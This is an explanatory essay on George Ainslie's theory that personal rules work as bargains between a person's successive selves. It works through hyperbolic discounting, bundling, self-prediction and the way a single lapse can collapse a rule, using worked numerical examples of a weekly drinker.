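# Personal rules as bargains with one's future selves, and why one lapse can collapse them

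## Temptation, discounting and what a personal rule is

A personal rule is a policy that someone adopts for a whole class of choices and keeps without outside enforcement, such as not drinking on weekdays or saving a tenth of every pay cheque. Most diets, budgets and vows of abstinence are personal rules. The person who made the rule can break it at any time, and the temptation never goes away, yet some people keep such a rule for decades while others lose it entirely after one exception. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has worked for more than forty years on a theory to explain both outcomes. Ainslie treats a personal rule as a bargain between a person now and the same person later, and his theory starts from how people value delayed rewards.

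The novelist John Cheever described life without a working rule in his journals, which Scott-Kakures quotes in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*. Year after year, Cheever read in them that he was drinking too much. He woke at three in the morning full of guilt and disgusted by everything about drink, yet he wrote that "each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle."

At night, Cheever preferred a larger-later reward (a clear head and an evening's work) to a smaller-sooner one (the drink). At noon he preferred the drink, and the next night he again preferred the clear head and the work. He had learned nothing new about whiskey between three in the morning and noon, but the drink was now close. A switch from the larger-later to the smaller-sooner reward that happens only because the sooner one is drawing near is called a preference reversal.

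### Three discount formulas

People discount a reward when they value it less because it lies further off. Write A for what the reward would be worth on the spot, D for the delay, and V for its value at present. Economists have mostly assumed exponential discounting:

V = A × δ^D

Here δ is the share of value that survives each unit of delay, so value falls by the same proportion every day. Psychologists more often use the hyperbolic formula that James Mazur published in 1987:

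V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and slowly after that. The third formula, quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, is an economists' approximation. A reward available now keeps its full value A, and anything later gets one extra markdown β on top of the exponential:

V = A × β × δ^D

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised quasi-hyperbolic discounting in 1968 to describe transfers between generations. David Laibson applied it to individual impulsiveness in the 1990s. Ainslie (2012) remarks in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* that economists adopted it largely because it keeps their mathematics tractable.

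Suppose now that someone can have 60 units of reward today or 100 tomorrow, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. At the moment of choice the 60 is worth 60, and the 100 is worth 100/2, or 50. The person takes the 60. A week earlier the same two rewards were worth 60/8 and 100/9, or 7.5 against 11.1, and the person fully intended to wait. The two values cross twelve hours before the smaller reward, at 40 each. (The numbers are for arithmetic only. Nobody has fitted them to a drinker.)

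| Formula | A week before | A day before | At the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 7.5 against 11.1 | 30 against 33.3 | 60 against 50 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 28.7 against 43.0 | 54 against 81 | 60 against 90 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 0.47 against 0.39 | 30 against 25 | 60 against 50 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 30 against 50 | 30 against 50 | 60 against 50 |

An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. At any distance D, they compare 60 × δ^D with 100 × δ^(D+1). The common factor δ^D cancels, leaving 60 against 100δ whether the choice is a week or a minute away. They therefore always wait if δ is above 0.6 and never wait if it is below. Someone who never waits may be very impatient, but they don't break a resolution because they never made one. The beta-delta discounter does reverse, but only when the smaller reward becomes immediate.

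The economist Robert Strotz was the first to make the general point. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he proved that a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will confirm it only if the discount rate is constant. Any other discount curve puts the person in what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle" with himself. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a curve that overvalues the near future, and saw evidence of it in the familiar sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next...". He drew the curve but gave no formula for it. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, connected Strotz's analysis with Richard Herrnstein's finding that animals divide their efforts between two sources of reward in proportion to how large, frequent and immediate the rewards are. If a reward's value is proportional to its immediacy, the discount curve is a hyperbola. The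 economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1980 of people who behave as if they had two selves, one wanting clean lungs and the other adoring tobacco, and Ainslie worked out how such selves deal with each other in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001).

### Do preferences really reverse?

Several laboratories gave pigeons a choice between a small, early helping of food and a larger one that came a fixed time later. The birds preferred the larger helping when both were far off but switched to the smaller as both came closer. In one of Ainslie's experiments, pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to prevent the choice from being offered later. Because the subjects were pigeons, Ainslie takes these results to show that the discount curve is not a product of culture or of the experimenter's hints.

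The human evidence needs more careful interpretation. Ainslie often asked roomfuls of people to choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 in three years. More than half usually chose the $100. When the choice was between $100 in six years and $200 in nine, nearly everyone chose the $200. In a published experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% preferred the smaller of two sums when it was immediate and the larger came four weeks later, but only 37% did when both were delayed by another 26 weeks.

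Those figures come from people who answered both questions on the same day. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) point out in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that such answers don't show anyone changing their mind. A teenager who needs money for a birthday present three weeks from now may sensibly prefer $100 today to $110 in four weeks, and also prefer $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six, without ever breaking a plan. To find out whether people break their plans, the experimenter has to ask them twice, once in advance and once when the sooner reward is available.

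Few studies have asked people to choose in advance and then again when the earlier reward was near, and their results conflict. Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again just before eating. Most changed their choice, nearly always from fruit to junk. Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25% more on Monday. When Friday came, the most common change was to the immediate money, but the patients may have known that their first choice did not bind them. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler ran a similar experiment with 38 business students, and most of the shifts were towards patience. Read and colleagues then ran two experiments by email, with choices that were binding or looked binding, and found shifts in both directions equally likely.

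Those last experiments paid largely in gift certificates, which may matter because people don't consume a gift certificate the moment it arrives. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, instead had workers divide some thirty to fifty minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. These workers did show present bias (the extra weight on the immediate that β stands for), and far more of it when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. Reversals over food and effort therefore look better supported than reversals over money, which gives some support to a theory about drinking and dieting.

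Even a real reversal is not proof that a discount curve caused it. Read and colleagues bring up a much-cited study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and changed their minds in labour. Almost all the changes came from first-time mothers, who had probably underestimated the pain. Women who had given birth before knew what it was like and mostly stuck to their plan. A change of mind based on new information is not a reversal in the sense needed here.

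### Is the curve a hyperbola?

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the discount curve. Many experiments find that people demand a higher rate of return per month over a short delay than over a long one, as a hyperbola implies. But the shorter delay in these comparisons also ends sooner, so either its length or its nearness could explain the result. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, separated the two in three experiments and found that length was responsible. People discounted more in total when a delay was divided into parts than when it was whole, a pattern called subadditive discounting, and their impatience did not decline as the same interval moved further into the future. *Thinking Outside the Euclidean Box* gives an example. Someone is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in one year, and between $150 in one year and $200 in two, yet prefers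 $200 in two years to $100 now. Neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic curve allows this. Read and Roelofsma, in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found subadditive discounting again with a different method called matching, in which people name the sum that would make two options equal.

Uncertainty can also produce this curve. A delayed reward may never arrive, and if the daily risk of losing it, called the hazard, is known and constant, that risk alone makes the reward's value fall exponentially. A person who doesn't know the hazard has to average over the possibilities, which makes the value fall quickly at first and then flatten. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that for one simple distribution of possible hazards the result is exactly 1/(1 + kD), where k is the average hazard. A sensible person could therefore have the curve in the running example.

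But such a person would not break the plan. Read and colleagues, building on work by Peter Sozou, explain that if the promise is still good after some time, that is evidence that the danger was small. In the running example, a week without trouble lowers the estimated hazard from 1 per day to 1/8 per day. Tomorrow's 100 is then worth 100/(1 + 1/8), or about 89, and the person waits as planned. So this kind of uncertainty can explain the answers people give on a single day, but not Cheever's behavior.

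Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, raise the possibility that the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes largely from mistakes, because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. The pattern was strongest in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their own valuations, it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complicated, and it appeared almost unchanged in calculation tasks that involved no delay. These findings weaken any argument that uses money questionnaires to show that hyperbolic discounting is inborn, but they weaken the evidence from pigeons much less.

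People also differ a great deal. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices about money. They found discounting in every country, and more variation within countries than between them. At least one of five departures from the standard economic model appeared in 54% of participants. The most common, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in 40.1%, so only a minority showed present bias. Subadditivity appeared in only 10.7%, on a stricter criterion, so it seems unlikely to account for everything either. Present bias was more frequent in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, a 2026 experiment in rural China. Among people in Yunnan who answered consistently, about half showed it for money and about 40% for health.

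Ainslie (2021) concedes part of this in *Willpower with and without effort*, reporting that in studies of individual differences, about half of adults make financial choices that fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. He thinks these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned techniques that compensate for it. That could well be true, and Strotz thought much the same. But it means that adults who appear to discount exponentially cannot count as evidence against the theory, so the case for it has to rest on studies of animals and young children.

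Preferences can reverse whenever the discount curve is steeper close up than far away, and beta-delta discounting meets that condition as well as Mazur's formula does. One finding favours Mazur's smoother curve. According to Ainslie, people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. All four rewards lie in the future, so β reduces their value equally and beta-delta discounting predicts no change. The curve's exact shape matters more when people weigh many future choices together, as they do in Ainslie's account of how personal rules work.

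### What counts as a personal rule

Strotz described two things people can do when they notice that their plans do not last. The first is to precommit, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments and gave up the interest. The second is to adopt only plans that one's later self will carry out. In the running example, a person who does this foresees taking the 60 and stops counting on the 100.

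A personal rule is a self-imposed policy for a class of choices, which a person keeps without outside enforcement while the temptation remains available. Precommitment devices, such as Ulysses' ropes or, more mildly, handing one's wallet to a spouse before a shopping trip, take the choice away or add a penalty to it. A drinker who pours the whiskey down the sink has precommitted, at least until he can buy more, while one who leaves the bottle on the shelf and does not drink from it is keeping a rule.

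Nor is it a matter of looking elsewhere. The children in Walter Mischel's well-known experiments, who had to wait for a better treat with a lesser one at hand, tried to divert their attention and to avoid thinking about how the treat would taste. Ainslie calls this suppression and considers it unstable, because sooner or later the person weighs the options again, and at close range the smaller one wins. Someone keeping a rule can look straight at the bottle, think about exactly how good the drink would be, and still decline it. Habit differs again, in that a habitual act runs off without much weighing at all. (Ainslie suspects that many admirable habits are really rules that have worked for so long that keeping them no longer takes effort.)

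When evening comes, the drinker in the running example still compares 60 with 50, because the morning's resolution has changed neither number. The resolution is only a memory of having wanted something else, and Strotz held that it is not rational to stick to a plan merely because it used to look best. The drinker can also have tonight's drink and nearly all the benefit of sobriety by keeping the rule from tomorrow on, and nobody else is there to forbid it. That plan beats abstaining tonight even for someone who sincerely wants a sober life, and it will be just as attractive tomorrow evening. Ainslie argues that the resolution can still matter because the drinker also reads tonight's choice as evidence of what he will do on all the later evenings, so much more than a single 50 depends on it.

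## How treating each choice as a precedent makes a rule hold

In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, Ainslie (2007) uses two separate hypotheses to explain why a single choice can carry so much weight. The first is that people become more patient when they decide about a whole series of similar temptations together. The second is that they can get this effect with nobody holding them to the series, if they take the present choice as a sign of how they will choose later. He thinks the evidence for the first is good, but admits that the second is much harder to test.

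### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the drinker is tempted once a week, on Friday evening, with the same rewards as before (60 on the spot for drinking or 100 the next day for staying sober) and the same hyperbolic curve. He now values drinking tonight at 60 and staying sober tonight at 50. For next Friday the values are 7.5 and 11.1, and for the Friday after that they are 4 and 6.25. He therefore wants to drink tonight and stay sober on every later Friday.

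Bundling means valuing the whole series together instead of one choice at a time. Ashe and Wilson (2020), in *A brief review of choice bundling*, give the example of a smoker who stops asking whether to smoke today and asks whether to smoke this month. If the discounted values simply add up, the drinker's two series compare like this:

| Fridays in the series | Drink every time | Abstain every time |
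|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| 6 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| 7 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| 52 | 96.9 | 109.0 |

Abstaining becomes worth more than drinking once the series includes seven Fridays. On the first Friday, drinking is ahead by 10 units because the drink is immediate. Each later Friday favors abstaining, by 3.6 units after one week, 2.25 after two and 1.6 after three. For a Friday n weeks away, the advantage is close to 40/(7n) when n is large. A sum of terms that shrink like 1/n grows slowly but without limit, so a long enough series will outweigh an initial advantage of any size.

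Treating the choices as a series doesn't change what an exponential discounter prefers. Each week of delay multiplies the value of both rewards by the same factor, δ^7. If S is the sum 1 + δ^7 + δ^14 and so on, drinking is worth 60 × S and abstaining is worth 100δ × S, so S cancels and the preference is the same as for a single Friday. With δ = 0.5, ten Fridays of drinking are worth 60.5 and ten of abstaining are worth 50.4, so the person drinks. With δ = 0.9, the values are 114.9 and 172.4, so the person abstains.

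Ainslie makes the same point with four rewards of 10 units each, the first due in 10 days and the others at 10-day intervals. (He doesn't specify the time unit, so this example uses days.) He sets both discount curves so that the nearest reward is worth exactly 1 now. The hyperbolic values are 1, 0.526, 0.357 and 0.270, which sum to 2.15. The exponential values are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which sum to 1.11. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08, while the exponential total stays below 1.2 no matter how many rewards are added.

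Ainslie also claims that bundling works so poorly with beta-delta curves that they nearly contradict the effect. Whether this is true depends on δ. The beta-delta discounter from the earlier table, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, prefers sobriety once just two Fridays are bundled, since the drinks are then worth 60 + 30 and the sober rewards 50 + 50. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the first pair is worth 60 against 40, and all later Fridays together narrow that gap by less than 2.7. Ainslie concedes that bundling can work for beta-delta discounters whose δ is already close to 1, but objects that nobody is born with such a shallow curve. Infants and animals discount steeply, so a theory of self-control that starts with a δ near 1 assumes part of what it set out to explain. This is a fair point about where patience comes from, but an economist who is content to start with patient adults can adopt the rest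 of Ainslie's argument, as Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later did.

The table assumes that the values of separate rewards add together. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso base this assumption on experiments by Mazur. In later experiments, students and rats chose more patiently when one decision settled several rewards. Ainslie thinks bundling rewards in this way explains why the old advice to decide on principle works. Aristotle had likewise blamed weakness of will on choosing by "particulars" instead of "universals".

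### Why "just this once" beats both series

In those experiments, the experimenter held the subjects to the series they had chosen. Nobody holds the drinker to his, so he has a third option, to drink tonight and abstain from next Friday on. Over ten Fridays, this plan is worth 60 for tonight plus 35.2 for the nine sober Fridays. The total of 95.2 is more than he would get from abstaining throughout (85.2) or drinking throughout (82.5).

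All the combinations fit in a small table, again over ten Fridays:

| | Abstains on later Fridays | Drinks on later Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains tonight | 85.2 | 72.5 |
| Drinks tonight | 95.2 | 82.5 |

Drinking tonight is better by 10, whatever he does later. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied two kinds of people who reason within such a table. Naive people expect to behave well from next week, while sophisticated people foresee that they will give in every time. Both kinds of drinker drink tonight. The sophisticated one can still pour the whiskey away beforehand, but foreseeing that he will give in doesn't help him once the bottle is in front of him.

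The naive drinker valued his plan at 95.2 because he expected nine sober Fridays to follow, but he never gets that value. Next Friday he faces the same numbers and makes the same exception, and after ten weeks he has drunk on every Friday. Asking him "If not now, when?" doesn't help because, as Ainslie remarks, he can always answer that conditions will be different next week.

Bundling cannot enforce a rule by itself. It explains why a drinker would accept a binding contract for ten sober Fridays, but it gives him no reason to refuse tonight's drink if he believes he can drink tonight and still stay sober on later Fridays.

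### How a lapse changes the forecast

The "just this once" plan depends on the drinker's prediction that he will abstain on later Fridays, which he cannot guarantee tonight. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that his best guide to how he will handle a future temptation is how he handles a similar one now. Next Friday he will have the same bottle and the same good intentions, so if he drinks tonight, he has evidence that he will drink then too. A choice is a precedent, or test case, when the person making it treats it as evidence of how he will choose later.

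Suppose that he puts the chance of abstaining on later Fridays at p if he abstains tonight and at q if he drinks. Nine later Fridays are worth 35.2 if he abstains on them and 22.5 if he drinks, a difference of 12.7. His two options are then worth:

Abstain tonight: 50 + 22.5 + 12.7p

Drink tonight: 60 + 22.5 + 12.7q

Abstaining is better if 12.7 × (p − q) is more than 10, that is, if a lapse would cut the chance of later compliance by more than about 0.79. If he looks a year ahead, the 51 later Fridays are worth 22.1 more sober than drunk, and the threshold falls to about 0.45. If he looks ten years ahead, it falls to about 0.28.

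Suppose a drinker thinks he will keep to his rule with probability 0.9 if he abstains tonight and 0.3 if he drinks. Looking ten weeks ahead, he values abstaining at 84.0 and drinking at 86.4, so he drinks. Looking a year ahead, he values abstaining at 106.8 and drinking at 103.6, so he abstains. His tastes and discount rate are the same in both cases.

Bundling is the special case in which p is 1 and q is 0. The drinker then compares only the top left and bottom right cells of the table, which are the two series from before. He ignores the "just this once" cell because he no longer believes that outcome is possible. With fewer than seven Fridays, no belief about precedent is enough to make the rule hold.

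These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the drink is worth 55 instead of 60, the cut he needs over ten weeks falls from 0.79 to 0.34. Nobody has measured p and q for a real drinker. The example does show that the theory depends on how far ahead a person looks, how tempting the single exception is, and how much that exception would change what they expect of themselves.

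The probabilities also have to lie in the right range. Ainslie (2013) writes in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* that abstaining seems worth the effort only if it is "necessary to maintain a credible pattern of abstinence". Someone who has broken the rule so often that p is only 0.3 cannot lose 0.45 by breaking it again. Someone so sure of himself that one drink would leave q at 0.85 doesn't lose enough either. The rule motivates a person who believes that he will probably keep it but that one lapse could easily collapse it.

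Traditional decision theory has little room for such half-confidence because it usually assumes that a clear-sighted person knows what their later self will prefer and therefore do. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Pettigrew reports Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne's objection that people know they sometimes resist temptation, so they shouldn't be certain they will give in. Peterson and Vallentyne propose treating one's own future choices as uncertain events like any others, as p and q do.

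Unlike forecasting the weather, forecasting one's own choices changes them. If the drinker expects to stay sober, he has more to lose by drinking, so he is more likely to abstain, and abstaining strengthens his expectation. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction. Ainslie and Monterosso add that attention strengthens this process. The drinker learns more about himself from a choice he regards as a test of his resolve than from a drink he takes without thinking, so regarding choices as tests makes them more predictive of his later behavior.

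This means two people with identical tastes and identical discount curves can settle into opposite habits. One starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, looks a year ahead, and abstains. The other starts with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. A lapse reduces the future value he expects by only 0.2 × 22.1, or 4.4, which is less than the 10 he gains by drinking, so he drinks. Both find their forecasts confirmed. Ainslie accepts this consequence and thinks it is the main reason economists, who want to predict choices from prior incentives, have avoided his model. This consequence also makes the model hard to refute, since an observer can nearly always explain a surprising choice by supposing a different forecast.

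Knowing which Friday is the last causes more trouble. On the last of ten Fridays, the drinker has nothing left to protect, and the drink wins by 60 to 50. On the fifth, six Fridays remain, which the first table shows is too few. A vow for exactly ten weeks should therefore fail by the fifth Friday. If the drinker foresees that, he has nothing to protect on the fourth either, and so on back to the first. So the ten Fridays in the sums have to mean how far ahead he looks from each Friday, rather than a fixed term. Yet people do get through Lent and other fixed periods of abstinence. The theory can explain this if breaking one vow also lowers confidence in others, and Ainslie does think that a lapse can damage the credibility of a person's promises to himself well beyond the one he broke.

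### A bargain between successive selves

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can last because each could lose future cooperation by defecting. Ainslie thinks a person's successive motivational states have roughly this relationship, which he calls intertemporal bargaining. On each Friday, a drinker wants a sober life over the long run but also wants an exception for that evening. Ainslie compares these states to a couple who both want to save money while each hopes to exempt a pet project, and to nations that avoid using even one nuclear weapon in case it leads to general nuclear war.

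Ainslie uses "selves" figuratively to mean one person whose preferences differ from one moment to the next. Each self can influence only later ones. Tonight's drinker cares what happens on later Fridays but cannot change earlier ones.

To show how such a game works, Ainslie plays a version of it with lecture audiences. He goes along the rows, and each person says "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating earns a dime for everyone in the room, including the player, while defecting earns a dollar for the player alone. He asks people to think only of their own winnings, and he stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty have played. If twenty people all cooperate, each ends up with two dollars, compared with one dollar if they all defect. A player who cooperates gives up 90 cents, so the choice pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected.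 Nobody could expect that after a run of defections, but a player may well worry that one defection would end a long run of cooperation.

The game illustrates the idea but provides little evidence for it. Ainslie reports that the lecture audiences and residents of drug rehabilitation programmes who played it cared more about how they looked to the others than about the money.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that successive selves can't be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a later self cannot punish an earlier one. In an ordinary repeated game, if one player cheats today, the other can retaliate tomorrow. But by next Friday, a person who drinks tonight will already have had the drink, and no one can take it away.

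Ainslie and Monterosso agree that later selves cannot retaliate and that the terms of the dilemma need changing, but they reply that lost confidence takes the place of retaliation. If next Friday's drinker remembers drinking the Friday before, he expects less sobriety in the weeks ahead. He then has less reason to give up his own drink, and he takes it out of self-interest, not to punish anyone. In the lecture game too, nobody gains by punishing a player who will not play again, yet a defection still makes later defections likely.

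Tonight's drinker already values those later Fridays, even if he won't be around to suffer their loss. If he thinks that drinking would make him lose most of them, he counts that loss now, as 12.7 × (p − q). The reply therefore answers Bratman's objection as far as deterrence goes, provided the drinker expects his later selves to lose confidence.

Johanna Thoma raises a different difficulty in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). In a story from Hume, two farmers could help each other with the harvest, but each is tempted to accept help without returning it. Each farmer's preferences stay the same, so it makes sense to say that cooperation leaves both better off. Thoma contrasts this with someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series during a coffee break but wants a second after watching the first. This person's preferences have changed, and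 by the new ones watching two was best, so there is no fixed standard by which stopping after one is better for everyone concerned.

That is right for a single coffee break, but in a long series of similar temptations, the tempted person also cares about the later ones. Even at the moment of greatest temptation, the Friday drinker ranks abstaining every time (85.2) above drinking every time (82.5), and next Friday's drinker will rank them the same way. Both can therefore gain from cooperating, judged by the preferences each has when he chooses.

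Pettigrew reports a further puzzle from Thoma. If successive selves are separate agents, reason cannot require them to cooperate, any more than it requires a person to put colleagues' interests first. If they are one person, it is unclear why tonight's preferences shouldn't replace this morning's. Ainslie's theory doesn't need to solve this puzzle, because it is meant to explain how people manage to resist, and a person who abstains because 106.8 is more than 103.6 is following tonight's preferences.

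### The smoker and the angel

The psychologist John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to isolate what makes abstaining once seem worthwhile. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whether or not she smokes this one. Ainslie has asked lecture audiences whether she has any reason to turn it down, and they emphatically said no, because the effort of resisting would be wasted.

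Now the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke after today, whatever she does now. The audiences still see no reason for her to refuse the cigarette, this time because it would be harmless. Ainslie thinks the same holds for any fixed amount of smoking in between, so if her future smoking is already settled, she may as well smoke now.

Without an angel, though, smokers who are trying to quit often do think a cigarette is worth refusing. The only difference is that their future smoking is now undecided, so the value of refusing must come from some connection between this cigarette and later ones. Ainslie and Monterosso say this connection cannot be a physical consequence of smoking, and conclude that the cigarette matters as a precedent.

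The angel in effect tells the smoker which column of the small table she is in. In either column, giving in is better by 10. Refusing can be better only when she doesn't know the column and thinks her choice is related to it.

The steps about the fixed futures are mostly persuasive. A cigarette does harm her slightly even if she never smokes another, and some people might refuse it because they had promised their children. Ainslie's audiences also answered aloud in a lecture hall, and he gives no count. Still, most readers will probably agree that the angel's news removes the main reason to refuse.

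The last step is weaker because nicotine can make tomorrow's craving worse, and that alone would give a smoker a reason to refuse tonight. The angel fixes all her later smoking, which removes both this reason and any effect of precedent, so the thought experiment cannot show which of the two was at work before. A temptation that doesn't chemically affect later cravings, such as skipping this month's payment into a savings account, would make a cleaner test. Ainslie (2007) concludes more carefully that people see self-control today as necessary only for its influence on later choices, and his audiences' answers do support that.

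These thought experiments fit poorly with what people say when Ainslie asks them directly. He asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they said no almost as often as yes. He concludes that people know how their willpower works but cannot easily put it into words, and that thought experiments help them express it. He may be right, but this means trusting people's intuitions about an imagined angel while setting aside their opinions about their own habits, and someone who doubted the theory could do the opposite. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2001) acknowledged that the existence of personal rules as he had described them "isn't proven". His case for them was that hyperbolic curves predict a limited war between a person's interests, and that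 bundling choices had made experimental subjects more patient. In later experiments, people also became somewhat more patient when told only that their present choice was the best indication of later ones.

### Does the choice cause later conduct or only reveal it?

Tonight's drink might help cause next Friday's, or it might only be a symptom of something that will lead to both, such as a weak will or a bad month at work. The formula with p and q does not distinguish between the two, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should.

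In causal decision theory, people weigh only what their act would bring about. In evidential decision theory, they weigh how good it would be to learn that they had done it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in an essay that Pettigrew discusses, applies both to someone who has watched one episode in a coffee break and will face the same temptation in every coffee break to come. Ahmed doubts that stopping today does much to cause the person to stop tomorrow, but he thinks it is evidence that they will. Causal decision theory would then recommend watching the second episode, while evidential decision theory might recommend going back to work.

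Suppose that drinking tonight lowers the forecast by 0.6, of which 0.2 is the effect of the drink itself and 0.4 reflects an existing weakness. An evidential reasoner counts the whole 0.6, which amounts to a loss of 13.3 units over a year. That is more than the 10 units he would gain by drinking, so he abstains. A causal reasoner counts only the 0.2, a loss of 4.4 units, so he drinks.

Ainslie describes self-prediction as "diagnostic thinking that is also causal". The drinker remembers what he did this Friday. The memory changes what he expects of himself next Friday, and that expectation changes how much he has to lose by drinking then. Each step is an ordinary cause, so a choice that is evidence about his will also affects what he does later. Even someone who weighs only the effects of his choices therefore has some reason to abstain, though only as much as these effects provide.

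Ainslie uses this idea to explain Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. A being who is very good at predicting people offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being has predicted that the person will take only that box, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Yet when Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave students the problem, many wanted to take only one box, which Shafir and Tversky attributed to magical thinking. Ainslie suggests instead that people are carrying over a sensible habit from ordinary temptation, where they predict their own behavior. There, the $1,000 is tonight's indulgence, the $1 million is a sober future they can believe in, and taking both boxes is giving in. People who know that they always give in cannot believe in that future,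 so they have no reason to hold back.

The comparison helps explain the students' intuition, but the two cases differ crucially because the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem are already fixed, while the drinker's later Fridays have not happened yet. Newcomb's problem is closer to the situation of the Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save, and who did good works partly as a sign that they were among the saved. Ainslie argues that even then, doing good in order to see oneself do good could be valid evidence of salvation, if the ability to keep up that confidence is what distinguishes the saved.

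Monterosso's angel example doesn't distinguish causal from evidential reasoners, because both would smoke. The smoker already knows exactly how much she will smoke, so refusing tonight's cigarette can neither change that amount nor tell her anything about it. The two reasoners would choose differently if the angel instead wrote the smoker's future on a card, sealed it in an envelope, and told her only that most people who smoke tonight have "a pack a day" on their card. The causal reasoner would smoke because the card is already written, while the evidential reasoner would refuse in the hope of a better card.

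Whether a lapse is a cause of later lapses or a symptom of a failing will matters less for explaining what people do than for understanding what the lapse does to them. A drinker who believes he will lose his sober year if he drinks tonight will abstain whether he thinks of the drink as a cause or as a symptom, and even if he is wrong on both counts. Suppose he drinks one Friday and has no memory of it by morning. His rule is as strong as before if lapses do their damage by changing what he believes about himself, but if the drink was a symptom of a failing will, the rule is in danger whether he remembers the drink or not.

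## Why one lapse can collapse a rule

A lapse is one breach of a rule, and a person can go back to following the rule the next week. A relapse is a return to the old pattern. A collapse is the loss of the rule's power to motivate, so that the person no longer sees enough reason to refuse the next time. In Ainslie's theory, a rule gets its force from the person's expectation of keeping it in the future, which also makes it liable to collapse after a lapse. Once the drinker has had the whiskey, he expects fewer sober Fridays, so he has less to lose by drinking the next week.

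### How the stake shrinks

The drinker who looks a year ahead has 22.1 units at stake in later sober Fridays. He forecasts a 0.9 chance of staying sober on those Fridays if he abstains tonight and a 0.3 chance if he drinks. Drinking tonight would gain him 10 units but lower the expected value of those Fridays by 0.6 × 22.1, or 13.3, so he abstains.

One Friday an old friend opens a rare bottle, and the drink is worth 65 instead of 60. Drinking now gains him 15 units and still costs 13.3, so he drinks. The next Friday he is back to ordinary whiskey worth 60, but he remembers the week before. Suppose he now puts his chance of keeping the rule at 0.5 if he abstains tonight and 0.2 if he drinks. (These figures fit the 0.3 he had forecast if he gives himself one chance in three of holding out this time.)

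| | Before any lapse | After one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if he abstains tonight | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Forecast if he drinks tonight | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fall in the forecast from drinking | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Cost of that fall | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Total value of abstaining | 106.8 | 98.0 |
| Total value of drinking an ordinary whiskey | 103.6 | 101.4 |

The fall of 0.3 is less than the 0.45 he needs, so he drinks again. If that second lapse leaves him with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.1, he gives up only 4.4 units by taking the next drink. Before the first lapse he could refuse any drink worth less than 63.3, so it took an exceptional evening to break the rule. Afterwards he can refuse only drinks worth less than 56.6, so he drinks on ordinary evenings too.

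With the same numbers, he can still return to his rule. On a Friday when the only drink on offer is a warm beer worth 55, drinking gains him 5 units and loses him 6.6, so he abstains, and his forecast may rise a little. But he knows the beer was easy to refuse, so he learns less from refusing it than he would from refusing whiskey.

A person's confidence in a rule can start to fall before she has broken it. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, describes a dieter facing tempting food. She guesses that she will resist, which makes the benefits of the diet seem likelier and gives her more to lose by eating. Then she thinks of a loophole. She might use it and later decide that it was a lapse, and this possibility alone lowers her confidence in the diet. Eating and refusing may now seem about equally good, so a small further consideration can decide between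 them.

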